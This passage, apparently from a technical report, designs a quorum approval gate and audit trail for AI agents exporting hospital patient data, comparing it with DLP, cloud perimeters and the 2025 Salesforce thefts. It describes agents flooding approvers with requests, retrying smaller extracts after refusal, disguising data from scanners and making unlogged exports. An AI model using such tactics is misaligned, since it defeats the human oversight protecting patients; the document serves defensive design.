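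### Machine delay and human delay

The gate's own computation takes almost no time. Kodathala and colleagues measured a prototype gateway that took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to respond to a request that required approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the approver's signature. These figures exclude network delay and the approver's response time. Hashing an 8 GB file takes longer, though usually less than a minute on a modern server.

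A person who spends five minutes reviewing a manifest takes about 86,000 times as long as the gateway. If nobody opens the approval request until the next morning, the delay is most of a day. A faster HSM or network card would not noticeably speed up an export that needs approval from a doctor who is in surgery.

The amount of work is easy to estimate. If the gate holds 60 requests a day and two people spend five minutes on each, the hospital needs

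60 × 2 × 5 = 600 minutes

or ten hours of attention a day. With three approvers the total is 15 hours, and if all five look at everything it is 25. Five minutes is plausible for a routine request. The nurses observed by Westbrook and colleagues took an average of 6.4 minutes for each double check, and they were checking a single dose. A full review of the university's export would take far longer because of the 300-row sample.

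The waiting time rises faster than the workload. Suppose the same two people handle all 60 requests in an eight-hour day. Each is busy for five hours, or 62.5 percent of the time. If requests arrive at random and reading times vary widely, the average wait before a person starts reading is

*w* = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

where *s* is the average reading time and *ρ* is the fraction of time that person is busy. Here *w* is about eight minutes. At 90 requests a day, each approver is busy 94 percent of the time, and the wait grows to 75 minutes. At 96 requests, they have no spare time and the queue keeps growing. The hospital can spread the load by sending each request to two of the five approvers, so that each person reads 24 a day and spends two hours on them. It would then lose the benefit of having three others available when one of the two is away.

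An agent can deliberately create a queue of approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven agent frameworks for a limit on requests within a run, and none had one. In five of them, a single model response could raise 20 requests at once. An approver tired by so many requests may approve a harmful one. The researchers' gateway allows one waiting request per session and three per user, merges duplicates, and locks out an agent after three refusals. In simulations, these limits reduced the success rate of flooding from 100 percent to between 45 and 60 percent. The exact figures are of little use to a hospital, but they show that limiting requests reduces an attacker's chances without improving the approver's decisions on the requests that remain.

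Requiring approval less often helps only if risky actions still need it. In another simulation from the same study, which assumed that each prompt made the next approval more likely, attacks succeeded 35 percent of the time when every action needed approval, and 31 percent when approval was required only for amounts and new payees. Most of the successes under the narrower policy came from actions that no longer needed approval. Approvers who see four bulk exports a month have time to read each one. If the hospital's gate produces 60 requests a day, the hospital should first find out which limit causes them.

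### Expiry and unanswered requests

A request that stays open indefinitely is dangerous because circumstances can change before someone approves it. An approver might tap "yes" on Monday to a request from Thursday, after the doctor who asked for the data has cancelled the study. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that run a model's tools and ask for approvals, and four of them waited for an answer with no time limit.

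The hospital needs a deadline for each request as well as an expiry time for each finished approval. If three people haven't approved a request within, say, 24 hours, the gate cancels it. A 24-hour limit will sometimes expire over a weekend before anyone has looked at the request. The hospital can count only working hours or set up a weekend rota, but it should not let an unanswered request open the gate.

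Under AWS's rule, silence and refusal have the same effect on the operation, but an agent should receive a different message for each. Otherwise, it may mistake a lack of response for a refusal. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a case in which a program that was shutting down answered an open request with "cancel", and the system treated this as a person's refusal. The paper recommends that stopping an agent should withdraw all its open requests, that the harness should reject any answer that arrives later, and that the model should be told that nobody refused.

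An agent may respond to a real refusal by trying another approach. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, saw the agent continue another way, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. If the hospital's approvers refuse to send the full table, the agent might ask for half of it, or for a summary with one line per patient. The approvers should be able to refuse the purpose as well as the file. The gate could then hold every later request from that agent for the same data or the same destination, however small, until a person has reviewed it.

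### Standing grants

If the hospital sends a disease registry a routine extract on 500 patients every week, three people would have to approve nearly identical manifests 52 times a year. A standing grant replaces these 52 rounds of approval with a single decision, which leaves the approvers more attention for unusual requests.

If one grant covers every transfer, one careless decision can release them all. Suppose the registry's address is false, and a 3-of-5 quorum has a 5.8 percent chance of missing this at each review. If the hospital reviews every weekly transfer and stops the series at the first refusal, an average of 0.06 bad transfers get through. If it issues one grant for the year, the chance of a mistake is still 5.8 percent, but a mistake releases all 52 extracts, so the average rises to three. Granting four transfers at a time lowers the average to about a quarter of a transfer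 and requires 13 reviews instead of 52. These figures assume that the approvers check the request afresh at each review. If they approve the extract out of habit after the first month, weekly reviews add much less protection.

For careful approvers, a grant can be safer than separate decisions on each request. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an attacker tried to redirect a repeated transfer to a new recipient. An approver who read each request but sometimes overlooked a changed name let the attack through 20 percent of the time. With a grant, the attack never succeeded, because the gateway compared the recipient with the approved one. With a careless approver, the same grants led to much worse results, as described in the earlier section on manifests.

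Permissions granted to coding agents tend to widen. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version of Anthropic's agent had written a rule that allowed some commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 5 percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules for general-purpose programming languages, which in practice permit almost anything. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". A user who writes such a rule probably has one harmless script in mind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as a general pattern: "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts.

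The hospital should therefore have the gate write the grant from a transfer the quorum has approved, so that the agent can't propose broad terms. The grant should fix the recipient and columns, limit the number of uses and the total number of patients, and have an expiry date. Any one approver should be able to cancel it. AWS advises making the riskiest operations ineligible for grants or having someone reconfirm them at set intervals. By that standard, the weekly extract could have a one-month grant, while every export of the full patient table would need three new signatures.

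Transfers under a grant should still count towards the hospital's shared limit on patients. Otherwise, ten such grants could together release the records of 5,000 different patients a week.

### The cost of physical presence

An organisation that doesn't trust remote approval can require approvers to attend in person. ICANN does this for the root key of the Domain Name System, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. ICANN coordinates the system and keeps the key in HSMs at two secure sites in the United States. Each site has seven outside volunteers who hold credentials for the HSMs, and at least three must normally travel there before anyone can use the key. They follow a written script in front of cameras, and a ceremony takes several hours.

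This works for ICANN because it normally needs only about four ceremonies a year. At each one, the HSM signs the material for the following three months, so the participants in effect issue a standing grant. When the pandemic stopped travel in April 2020, some volunteers sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN staff by courier and took part remotely. Because meetings had become harder to arrange, that ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of three. A hospital with busy approvers would face the same pressure to make each approval cover a longer period.

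A meeting that takes three people 90 minutes each uses four and a half hours of the hospital's staff time. That is manageable for a few exports of the full table each year but impossible for 60 requests a day. Meeting in person makes impersonation much harder and removes the risk from a stolen phone. It can also make the approvers less independent, because a junior doctor will find it harder to refuse while two senior colleagues wait to approve. Each approver should study the manifest alone and record a decision before the meeting.

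## The audit record

Even a careful quorum can approve a bad export, and data can leave by a route missing from the inventory. To detect either afterwards, an auditor should be able to establish who requested an export, who the approvers were and what they agreed to, what the gateway sent, and whether anything left without approval. The auditor can't establish the last point from the gate's own log, because a transfer that bypasses the gate leaves no entry there.

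Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends fixing four things before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Three people approve every bulk export" is too vague to meet this standard. The hospital could instead claim that every March transfer over the limits in version 7 of its export policy had three valid approvals before it left. If the list of approvals is complete, one authenticated transfer without the required approvals contradicts the claim. The claim is supported if the records cover every transfer and show that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

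### The record of the university's request

| What the auditor asks | What the record contains | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The agent's registered key, the employee who started its session, and the time | The gateway |
| What did the approvers agree to? | The manifest for 2 million patients and 7.8 GB, and its hash | The component that froze the table |
| Which rules applied? | Version 7 of the limits and of the list of approvers | The gateway |
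| Who agreed? | Three signatures on the manifest's hash, and any refusals | The approvers' own devices |
| What checked the approvals? | The gateway's attestation and the serial number of the release ticket | The gateway's TPM and the HSM |
| What left? | The hash of the released file and the destination's key | The gateway |
| How much left? | 8.03 GB on the switchable line, from 14:02 to 14:13 | A counter on separate equipment |

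The counter reads 8.03 GB instead of 7.8 because it also counts packet headers, which add about 3 percent in this example.

The audit record must include the policy version because limits change. If someone raised the limit on Monday night and restored it on Tuesday morning, a transfer in between would look permitted under the rules at the time, and the auditor would need to see who had changed the limit.

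The record should also include refusals and expired requests. If it omitted the refusal of the hospital's first manifest, the auditor would see only one request and three approvals. The record would look the same if an agent had submitted ten versions until one was approved.

### What existing logs leave out

An HSM can log only what reaches it, such as a login, an operation and the key involved. In the designs described earlier, it handles a hash or a 32-byte data key, so its log can't show how many patients a file covers.

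Cloud services record more of the context. For each request to its Multi-party approval service, AWS keeps the team, the operation, the requester's comments, the start and end times, each approver's response and when they gave it, and the final status. The list, which is not exhaustive, includes neither a hash of the data nor a count of the bytes sent. CloudTrail, AWS's general activity log, records changes to settings and permissions by default. It records reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns that on, so a hospital that hasn't may be unable to tell which files an agent copied.

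Tools built for agents also have gaps. The prototype by Sambrook and Sovio writes its audit entries to an ordinary program log, without hash chains or signatures, and they advise adding both before production use. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, does require tamper-evident records for agents. But Zhao points out that its seven minimum fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum and show only that an agent had sent a file, without identifying who received it.

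### How a hash chain exposes a deletion

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, also numbers the entries, so the hash of entry *k* is

*H*ₖ = SHA-256(*H*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *k* ‖ contents of entry *k*)

Part of the hospital's log might look like this, with each hash cut to four characters:

| No. | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
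|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | The agent requests the table with names and addresses | 7c1e | a93f |
| 412 | An approver refuses | a93f | 05d2 |
| 413 | The hospital freezes a new copy without them | 05d2 | e8b4 |
| 414 | The third approval of the new manifest arrives | e8b4 | 61c7 |

If an administrator deletes entry 412, the entry numbers jump from 411 to 413. Entry 413 also still lists 05d2 as the previous hash, although entry 411, now directly above it, has the hash a93f. A checking program finds both faults.

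A more careful administrator would renumber the later entries and recompute their hashes. The new chain has no faults, but it ends in a different hash, say 2d90. Only someone who noted 61c7 the night before can tell that the log has changed. The same is true if the administrator cuts off the last few entries, since the shorter chain is still valid. A copy of the latest hash therefore has to be kept somewhere the administrator can't reach.

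### Signed log heads and witnesses

The log server can publish that copy as a signed log head. An example in *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification, has three lines: the log's name, the number of entries (20,852,163) and one hash that covers them all. The server's signature follows.

The signature alone doesn't stop the hospital from falsifying the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an organisation runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. Whoever controls the server can sign a log head for a rewritten history, or show one history to the auditor and another to the hospital's board, which security engineers call a split view.

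A transparency log deals with this through witnesses, outside parties that countersign log heads. Before signing a new head, a witness checks that the log has only added entries since the last head it signed. The witness can check this from a short proof, without reading the whole log, because the entries are arranged in a Merkle tree. *Right to History* (2026) cites a finding by Crosby and Wallach that a 3 KB proof is enough for a log of 80 million events.

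One countersignature is weak evidence. According to a message on the mailing list of the logging project Sigsum (2022), it shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness. If the auditor requires signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting heads of the same length need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. If the auditor required only two, the hospital could show one history to two witnesses and a different one to two others.

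transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes an existing witness network of 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitness, held by custodians around the world. One team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, and the post calls for more independent operators. The main benefit for the hospital is that witnesses check only the log's structure, so it can publish a log head without revealing anything about patients. For the same reason, witnesses can't verify whether an entry is true.

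### Events missing from the log

All of these methods protect only the entries a log contains. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its recorder guarantees the integrity of recorded events, but not that every event reaches the recorder.

Zhao proves that a better check of the same log cannot remove this limit. Suppose an agent made three approved exports in March and logged them. If it also made a fourth without approval and didn't log it, the log would be identical and would still pass every check. No check that uses only the log can therefore establish that every export was approved. The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it write the log, and that there is no other record of the fourth export.

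*Hearsay* (2026) tested a ledger, written by a separate process, that captures every message between a model and its harness. Comparing the ledger with the harness's own record reveals both events the harness left out and events it made up. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the harness's record flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while comparing it with the ledger flagged all 28. *Hearsay* also found that simply giving readers the ledger did not improve their answers, and that most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words. The hospital should have a program compare its records rather than rely on an auditor to read them.

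The gateway can also stay closed until the log server confirms that it has stored the release entry. This prevents unrecorded exports through the gateway, but a fault in the log server will stop all bulk exports.

### Matching approvals with traffic

For exports that go around the gate, the second writer can be a byte counter on the outgoing link. It should be on separate equipment with a different administrator, so that one person can't alter both records. If *N* is the number of bytes counted, *A* the number in approved transfers and *v* the share added by packet headers, the unexplained traffic is

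*E* = *N* − (1 + *v*) × *A*

Suppose the gate's log for March lists four exports on the switchable line, totaling 10 GB. Headers add 3 percent, so the counter should read 10.3 GB. If it reads 18.54 GB, the extra 8.24 GB equals the size of one more copy of the full 8 GB table, including headers.

The comparison is less sensitive on the everyday line, where the hospital sends 200 MB a day, or about 6 GB in 30 days. If headers add between 2 and 4 percent, the expected total is uncertain by 120 MB, enough to hide 30,000 full records. On the switchable line, the auditor can also check when data was sent. That line should carry nothing unless a ticket is active, so even 1 MB at any other time needs an explanation.

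The auditor should also look for approvals without matching traffic. The transfer may have failed, or the data may have left some other way, such as on a disk.

Unexplained bytes prove that data left but not who sent it. In Zhao's hypothetical case, a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. People also use the account, so the auditor can't tell who sent the fourth. The hospital should give each agent its own login and have the counter record which machine sent the data.

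The method does not work for copies made inside a cloud service, because they never cross the hospital's link. The auditor then needs the provider's list of copies and shared datasets, and has to trust that the provider kept it properly.

### Signature, presence and understanding

"Dr. Lind approved this export" can mean that her key signed the manifest, that a person was present when it signed, or that she understood what she was approving. People often conflate these claims, although each needs different evidence.

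An ordinary digital signature supports the claim about the key, and an outsider can check it with only the public key. Some systems instead use a message authentication code, which needs less computation and is computed from the message and a secret that both sides share. The gate can check such a code, but it could also have written it, because it holds the same secret. An outside auditor can't tell who wrote the code, and giving the auditor the secret would only let the auditor forge codes too. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that the receipts in *aiAuthZ*, which Kodathala also built, have this weakness. They also examined the interfaces of ten agent runtimes and found none that produces an approval record a third party can verify.

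The signature still has to be traceable to Dr. Lind. If an administrator could register a new key under her name, signatures made with that key would verify without showing that she had signed anything. The record therefore needs the list of keys in force on the day of the signature and evidence of who registered hers.

The evidence that an approver was present is a marker that a WebAuthn security key includes in the data it signs. A program that imitates a security key can set this marker with nobody there, so the hospital should accept only approved models and record the model when an approver registers. A "yes" logged by the agent's own chat window is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that something happened under the approver's account.

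No entry can prove that an approver understood what she signed, and a signature doesn't even prove that she saw the true manifest. The hospital can record which display program ran, how long the manifest was open, and how each approver did on planted requests. These records can reveal a careless review more reliably than they can confirm a careful one. An approver who had a manifest with 44 columns open for nine seconds didn't read it, but one who had it open for 20 minutes may simply have been away from the screen.

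### Personal data in the record

The record is sensitive. It names the employees who refused a request, and the gate's running count depends on lists of patients whose data has been exported. The log should store the table positions of the 300 sample rows the approvers saw, not the rows themselves. An auditor can use those positions to retrieve the rows while the frozen copy exists.

Replacing patient numbers with hashes doesn't make them anonymous. There are only 2 million numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in seconds and look for matches.

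Deleting an old entry would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive part of each entry and leaving the encrypted text out of the chain's hash. The hash covers only a digest of the contents and the decision. After the retention period, the system clears the encrypted part and logs the deletion, and the chain still verifies. If the contents are as short as a patient number, someone could guess them from the digest, so the hospital should mix in a random number before hashing and erase that number along with the encrypted part.

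A complete audit record also has no effect on the data after release. It can prove that the university received 2 million exported records on a Tuesday, which helps the hospital inform patients or enforce the study agreement. But the hospital can't use it to get the data back or to find out that a researcher later copied the data to a laptop.

### Record-keeping and two-person rules in the EU AI Act

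The EU AI Act requires some of this evidence, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The article doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or a second writer. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Six months would be too short for a hospital that limits exports over any 12-month period, because the auditor might not have enough logs to check the count.

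The Act's two-person rule is much narrower than an export quorum. Article 14(5) concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 12 requires the log to record the times of use, the reference database, the input that produced the match and the people who verified it.

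A recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The hospital's gate is stricter because it never counts a requester's approval of their own export.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, and the list of amendments in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 alone. The official text on EUR-Lex gives these dates:

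- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.
- **2 August 2030** for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Other systems already in use before the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. An agent that only drafts letters and prepares extracts may not be high-risk, and even if it were, Article 14(5) wouldn't require two people to approve its exports.

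## Comparison with data-loss-prevention controls

A hospital considering an export gate may already use data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects content and context to detect or block the release of sensitive data. The hospital may also restrict where its cloud services can send data. The gate is worth adding only if it stops exports that these controls would miss.

### How DLP recognises sensitive data

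The simplest method is pattern matching, which searches for text with a known form. Suppose the hospital's patient numbers have ten digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the other nine. The program looks for ten digits in a row, calculates what the last one should be, and reports a match if it is correct. About one random number in ten also passes, so a spreadsheet of 500 ten-digit invoice numbers would produce about 50 false matches. The hospital can reduce these by requiring a word such as "patient" nearby. An agent can evade the pattern by writing the digits as words.

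Document fingerprinting detects text that the hospital has registered in advance. The program splits a document into short, overlapping runs of words and stores a hash of each. It hashes outgoing text the same way and counts the matches. This catches a paragraph pasted into an email but not a paraphrase, which a language model can write in seconds. For tables, the program can hash individual values and report a match when a surname and a patient number from the same row appear together.

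A trained classifier learns from examples to distinguish one type of document, such as discharge letters, from others. It can recognise a new letter, even a reworded one, but it outputs only a score. If the hospital lowers the score that triggers an alarm, it catches more leaks but also gets more false alarms.

When somebody has already put a sensitivity label on a confidential file or database column, the program doesn't have to recognise the contents. This method fails when nobody applied a label, or when an agent copies the text into a new file without the label.

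All four methods need a sensor that can read the data. A sensor on a laptop or server can read a file before another program encrypts it, but it covers only the machines where the hospital has installed it. A network sensor inspects outgoing traffic, usually by decrypting and re-encrypting web connections, and misses data that takes another route. A sensor for cloud services checks stored files and sharing settings, often after somebody has already shared the file.

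Even an accurate DLP program raises mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose the hospital sends 10,000 messages a day and five of them should not leave. If the program flags 90 percent of such messages and 1 percent of the others, it raises about 104 alarms a day, of which four or five are real. Blocking every flagged message would stop about 100 legitimate ones a day. If the program only sends alerts, the data may be gone before anyone reads the alert. These rates are assumptions, and the real ones depend on the hospital's letters and files. The hospital can measure them by sending test messages with invented patients and checking a sample of alarms by hand.

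Even a perfect classifier would flag every referral letter, because they all contain patient data. To decide which letters may leave, the hospital also has to consider the sender, the destination and the amount of data.

### Row limits and approvals in Snowflake

Some data platforms now apply data-movement limits directly to agents. Snowflake's *Data movement policies* describes controls for databases that the company hosts for customers. An administrator tags sensitive tables or columns and sets the maximum number of rows for each type of movement, such as copying to outside storage or access by an agent. A limit of zero blocks the movement. Snowflake blocks operations above the limit or allows them with an alert, but does not send them to a person for approval.

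Snowflake applies its row limits to each statement separately, so an agent limited to 1,000 rows could read all 2 million patient records in 2,000 queries. If an agent runs a command that copies data to outside storage, the copying limit applies instead of the agent limit, so a hospital that set only the agent limit to zero would still let agents export data this way. Copying a whole database copies its policies without their rules, so the new copy may have no row limits until somebody adds them again.

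Snowflake has a separate feature that does require approval. It became generally available on 4 August 2026, according to Snowflake's *Aug 4, 2026* (2026), a release note. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* lists 13 protected operations:

- Six are administrative: changing the approval rules themselves, disabling multi-factor authentication or resetting passwords, managing customer-held encryption keys, granting or revoking administrator roles, changing the guardrails on Snowflake's AI features, and changing how long the system retains old data.
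- Four change the rules on networks, sessions, authentication or passwords.
- Three change the connections through which other systems log in or manage users.

The actions that require another person's approval don't include exporting data or changing a data movement policy, so an administrator who owns such a policy can raise its row limit and export the table alone. The feature does protect the account against a hijacked administrator, which is the purpose Snowflake gives for it.

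Parts of the design of Snowflake's multi-party approval would still suit an export gate. One refusal ends a request, and program accounts can't be approvers, so an agent with such an account can't vote. After approval, the requester has to run exactly the same command within three days. Kawabata (2026), in *[New Feature] Snowflake's Multi-party Approval is now generally available*, tested the feature and confirmed that an altered command needs a new request. An export gate would have to freeze the data as well as the command.

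Other defaults are weaker than the hospital's rules. They require two approvals, but a requester who is also an approver can supply one. In one of Kawabata's tests with self-approval allowed, a command ran although nobody had voted on the new request. Kawabata thought an earlier approval of the same command might still have been valid and warned against treating the result as normal behaviour. An export gate must accept each approval only once to prevent this. Snowflake's support staff can also intervene in an emergency after a formal request, so the customer has to trust them too.

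### Cloud perimeters

A cloud perimeter is a set of rules in a cloud provider's permission system that restricts which accounts, networks and storage locations can exchange data. The system checks every request for who sent it, where it came from and where the data would go. It can block an agent from copying a patient table to another cloud customer's account, even if the agent has a valid login.

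Snowflake lets administrators require external storage locations to use a connection they have configured in advance, and block exports to an address typed into the command itself. Changing these settings isn't among the 13 operations that can require approval from several people.

A perimeter checks only where data is going, so paraphrasing or encrypting the data doesn't weaken it. But it allows any file to go to a listed destination. If the hospital lists a popular file-sharing service without specifying which account may receive data, an attacker with an account there can receive the table too.

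### The Salesforce thefts of 2025

In two campaigns against customers of Salesforce, a cloud service where companies keep customer records, attackers took data out through connections that the victims had authorised.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes criminals who phoned employees and posed as IT support. They talked employees into entering a code that connected the criminals' own copy of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for moving large amounts of data, to the company's Salesforce account. They also asked for login codes, which got them past multi-factor authentication. One thief took small portions and had about 10 percent of the data when the victim noticed and cut off access. Another began with small test queries and quickly moved on to whole tables. Business contact details were also stolen from one of Google's Salesforce accounts.

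The attackers in the second campaign didn't need phone calls. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 8 and 18 August they used stolen OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies connect to their Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attackers used Drift's access directly, so improving the chat agent's judgement wouldn't have helped.

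Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker logged in on 12 August, spent hours studying the account on 14 August and looked up Salesforce's limits on automated requests. On 17 August, a single bulk job copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. The attacker deleted the job 24 seconds later. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August from Salesforce and Salesloft, the company behind Drift.

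Salesforce checked the token and the connector's permissions, limited automated requests and kept logs that Cloudflare later used to reconstruct the attack. None of these controls stopped the job, because Salesforce treated it as a valid request from an approved connector. After the theft, Cloudflare searched the stolen text with pattern matching, a common DLP technique, and found 104 of its own access tokens. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks lost Salesforce data in the same campaign. A DLP sensor on a company's own network can't detect a transfer from Salesforce to an attacker, so these losses don't show that DLP fails to recognise such data.

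A network perimeter did stop one theft, at the identity company Okta. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that someone tried a stolen Drift token on the company's Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from certain network addresses. Okta considers this restriction the most important control in its case. It would not have helped if the attacker had worked from an allowed address, such as that of a hijacked server at the supplier. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that the same method of attack came back in late October through another connected application, and that Okta again avoided a breach.

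An export gate would have had to be inside Salesforce, between the bulk interface and the results, and hold any job that exceeded the connector's usual volume. A gate in Cloudflare's building would have made no difference. Salesforce already has a check at that point for customers who buy its extra monitoring. According to ElAhdan, McWhirt and colleagues (2025), in *Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines*, it can block a large download, notify staff or ask the user to authenticate again. A second login by the same user doesn't meet a quorum, which requires approval from several people, and Salesforce rather than the customer would have to build that requirement into the check. A customer could instead encrypt sensitive fields with a key in its own HSM before uploading them. A thief would then get unreadable text, but Salesforce couldn't search those fields and support staff would need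 another program to read them.

To guard against the phone campaign, the gate would also have had to require a quorum for connecting a new application. A caller would then have had to deceive at least two employees.

Volume alarms inside the service are easier to add, though the threshold is hard to choose. ElAhdan and colleagues give an example rule that flags at least 50 requests and 100 MB of results within an hour. An attacker who kept to 99 MB an hour could take an 8 GB table in about three and a half days without triggering it. They also warn that most false alarms from such rules come from scheduled transfers. A standing grant could reduce these false alarms, because the system could compare each scheduled transfer with terms that people had already approved.

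### Six situations compared

In the table, DLP has sensors on the hospital's computers and network, and the perimeter allows only listed addresses. The rate cap is 100 kbit/s on the everyday line, and the gate uses the patient limits proposed earlier.

| Situation | DLP | Perimeter | Rate cap | Export gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The university's agreed export | Blocks it unless staff add an exception | Allows it if the university is listed | Delays it by about a week | Releases it after three approvals |
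| A misled agent sends the whole table | Probably stops it | Stops it unless the address is listed | Stretches it to about a week | Holds it |
| A leaked password | Catches it in a recognisable form | Stops it unless the address is listed | No effect | No effect |
| A slow leak in ordinary letters | Probably misses it | Allows it to listed addresses | No effect | Limits it to about 30,000 patients a year |
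| A stolen connector credential | Misses it without a sensor in the cloud service | Stops it from unlisted addresses | No effect | Holds it only if built into the cloud service |
| A 10 MB encrypted archive | Can't read it, but can block all such files | Stops it unless the address is listed | Delays it by 13 minutes | Holds it |

The university's export contains the data that DLP is supposed to stop. Making an exception for the university or listing it in the perimeter would let the export through, but would also let through the earlier version with names and home addresses. The quorum judges the file itself, so it can approve this version and refuse the earlier one.

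If a misled agent sends the whole table as plain text, DLP should recognise some of the 2 million patient numbers, but it may recognise none if the agent first rewrites them in an unusual form. The perimeter stops the transfer in any form unless the attacker has access to a listed destination. The cap gives staff about a week to notice the transfer, and the gate blocks it unless three approvers accept an unfamiliar address.

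DLP has its clearest advantage in detecting credentials. Some have a fixed form, such as the AWS access keys beginning with "AKIA" that Larsen and colleagues say the Drift attackers looked for, so a program can find one in a single line of text. That same line passes through the rate cap in a few milliseconds and is far below the gate's limits.

In the slow leak, an agent adds a few extra patients' details to letters that go to approved clinics. Each letter looks ordinary to DLP, and the perimeter allows the address. The gate doesn't stop the leak either, but its 12-month limit caps it at about 30,000 patients beyond normal work, or 1.5 percent of the table.

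An attacker using a stolen connector credential bypasses every device in the hospital's building. DLP in the cloud service might recognise the data, but an alert may arrive too late when a theft takes three minutes. The perimeter is the easiest control to apply here because the service only has to reject the token when it is used from an unknown address.

DLP cannot read an encrypted archive, and blocking every unreadable file would also stop a clinic from receiving properly protected records. The approval gate must hold unreadable files too, because it cannot determine how many patients' records they contain, but its approvers can ask for the readable original and release the file if the contents are harmless.

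### Whether the gate is worth adding

The best argument for the gate is that it fails in a different way from DLP. DLP usually passes data it doesn't recognise, whereas the gate holds a large transfer even if nobody can tell what is in it. An attacker who disguises data in a new way may get past DLP but still has to get a large transfer through the gate. The gate needs readable data to count patients, so this advantage is strongest for large or encrypted files and weakest for short lists in an unusual format.

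An opponent can reply that the gate takes staff time and delays research, yet misses secrets that are small in volume but can do great harm. The Drift attackers exported everything and then searched it for credentials, so a volume limit inside Salesforce would probably have held their bulk job. If they had searched inside Salesforce and copied only the cases that mentioned a password, the limit might never have applied.

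An organisation that never needs to send out a whole table can instead set the limit to zero, as Snowflake allows, and require a quorum only to change that limit. It would get most of the protection without reviewing any manifests.

The hospital should start with DLP and a perimeter because they cover the thousands of small transfers that the gate doesn't check. The gate is worth adding because the hospital sometimes has a good reason to release a large table, and neither DLP nor a list of addresses can determine whether a study needs the records of 2 million patients. The delay is tolerable at a few exports a month.

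### DLP findings in the manifest

The controls work better together if DLP supplies evidence and the quorum makes the decision. For the university's request, the combined process would be:

1. The perimeter rejects the request immediately if the university isn't a listed recipient.
2. The component outside the agent's control freezes the table.
3. DLP scans all 2 million rows of the frozen copy before anyone encrypts it.
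4. The component adds the findings and the scanner's version to the manifest, so the approvers' signatures cover them too.
5. Fixed rules return the request if the scan finds something that must never leave, such as a working password.
6. The approvers judge the remaining findings along with the purpose, columns and destination.
7. After three approvals, the gateway releases the copy. The network's DLP sensor lets it through because the release ticket contains the manifest's hash.

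The last step replaces the permanent exception for the university with one that covers a single file. Transfers below the gate's limits still go through DLP and the perimeter.

Unlike the approvers' sample of 300 rows, the scan covers the whole table, but the approvers need to know how reliable its findings are. Suppose the scanner reports 212 phone numbers in the free-text notes. Staff check 50 of them and find that 40 are real, which suggests that 80 percent of the findings are correct. In a separate test, the scanner finds 90 of 100 invented numbers planted in a copy of the notes. The estimated number of real phone numbers is

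212 × 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 188

The scanner reported 212 findings in the notes and probably missed about 19 numbers. That estimate is reasonable only if the planted numbers resemble the real ones. Deleting the findings would therefore not remove every number, and the approvers might prefer to remove the whole column. Either change requires a new frozen copy, a new scan and three new signatures.

AWS recommends showing reviewers the proposed action, the data sources, the possible consequences and the agent's reasoning, with the main points highlighted. The hospital should be cautious about including the reasoning, because a persuasive explanation could cancel the benefit of a trusted display in the simulations described earlier. The findings should appear as counts with examples. They should not include an overall verdict such as "safe", because it could encourage approvers to read less carefully.

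The scanner can read the whole table, so the hospital must include it in the inventory of possible leaks. The scanner should run on the hospital's own servers, because a supplier-hosted DLP service would receive the table before anyone had approved its release. If the scanner crashes, the manifest should show that no scan took place, since an approver could mistake an empty list of findings for a clean result.
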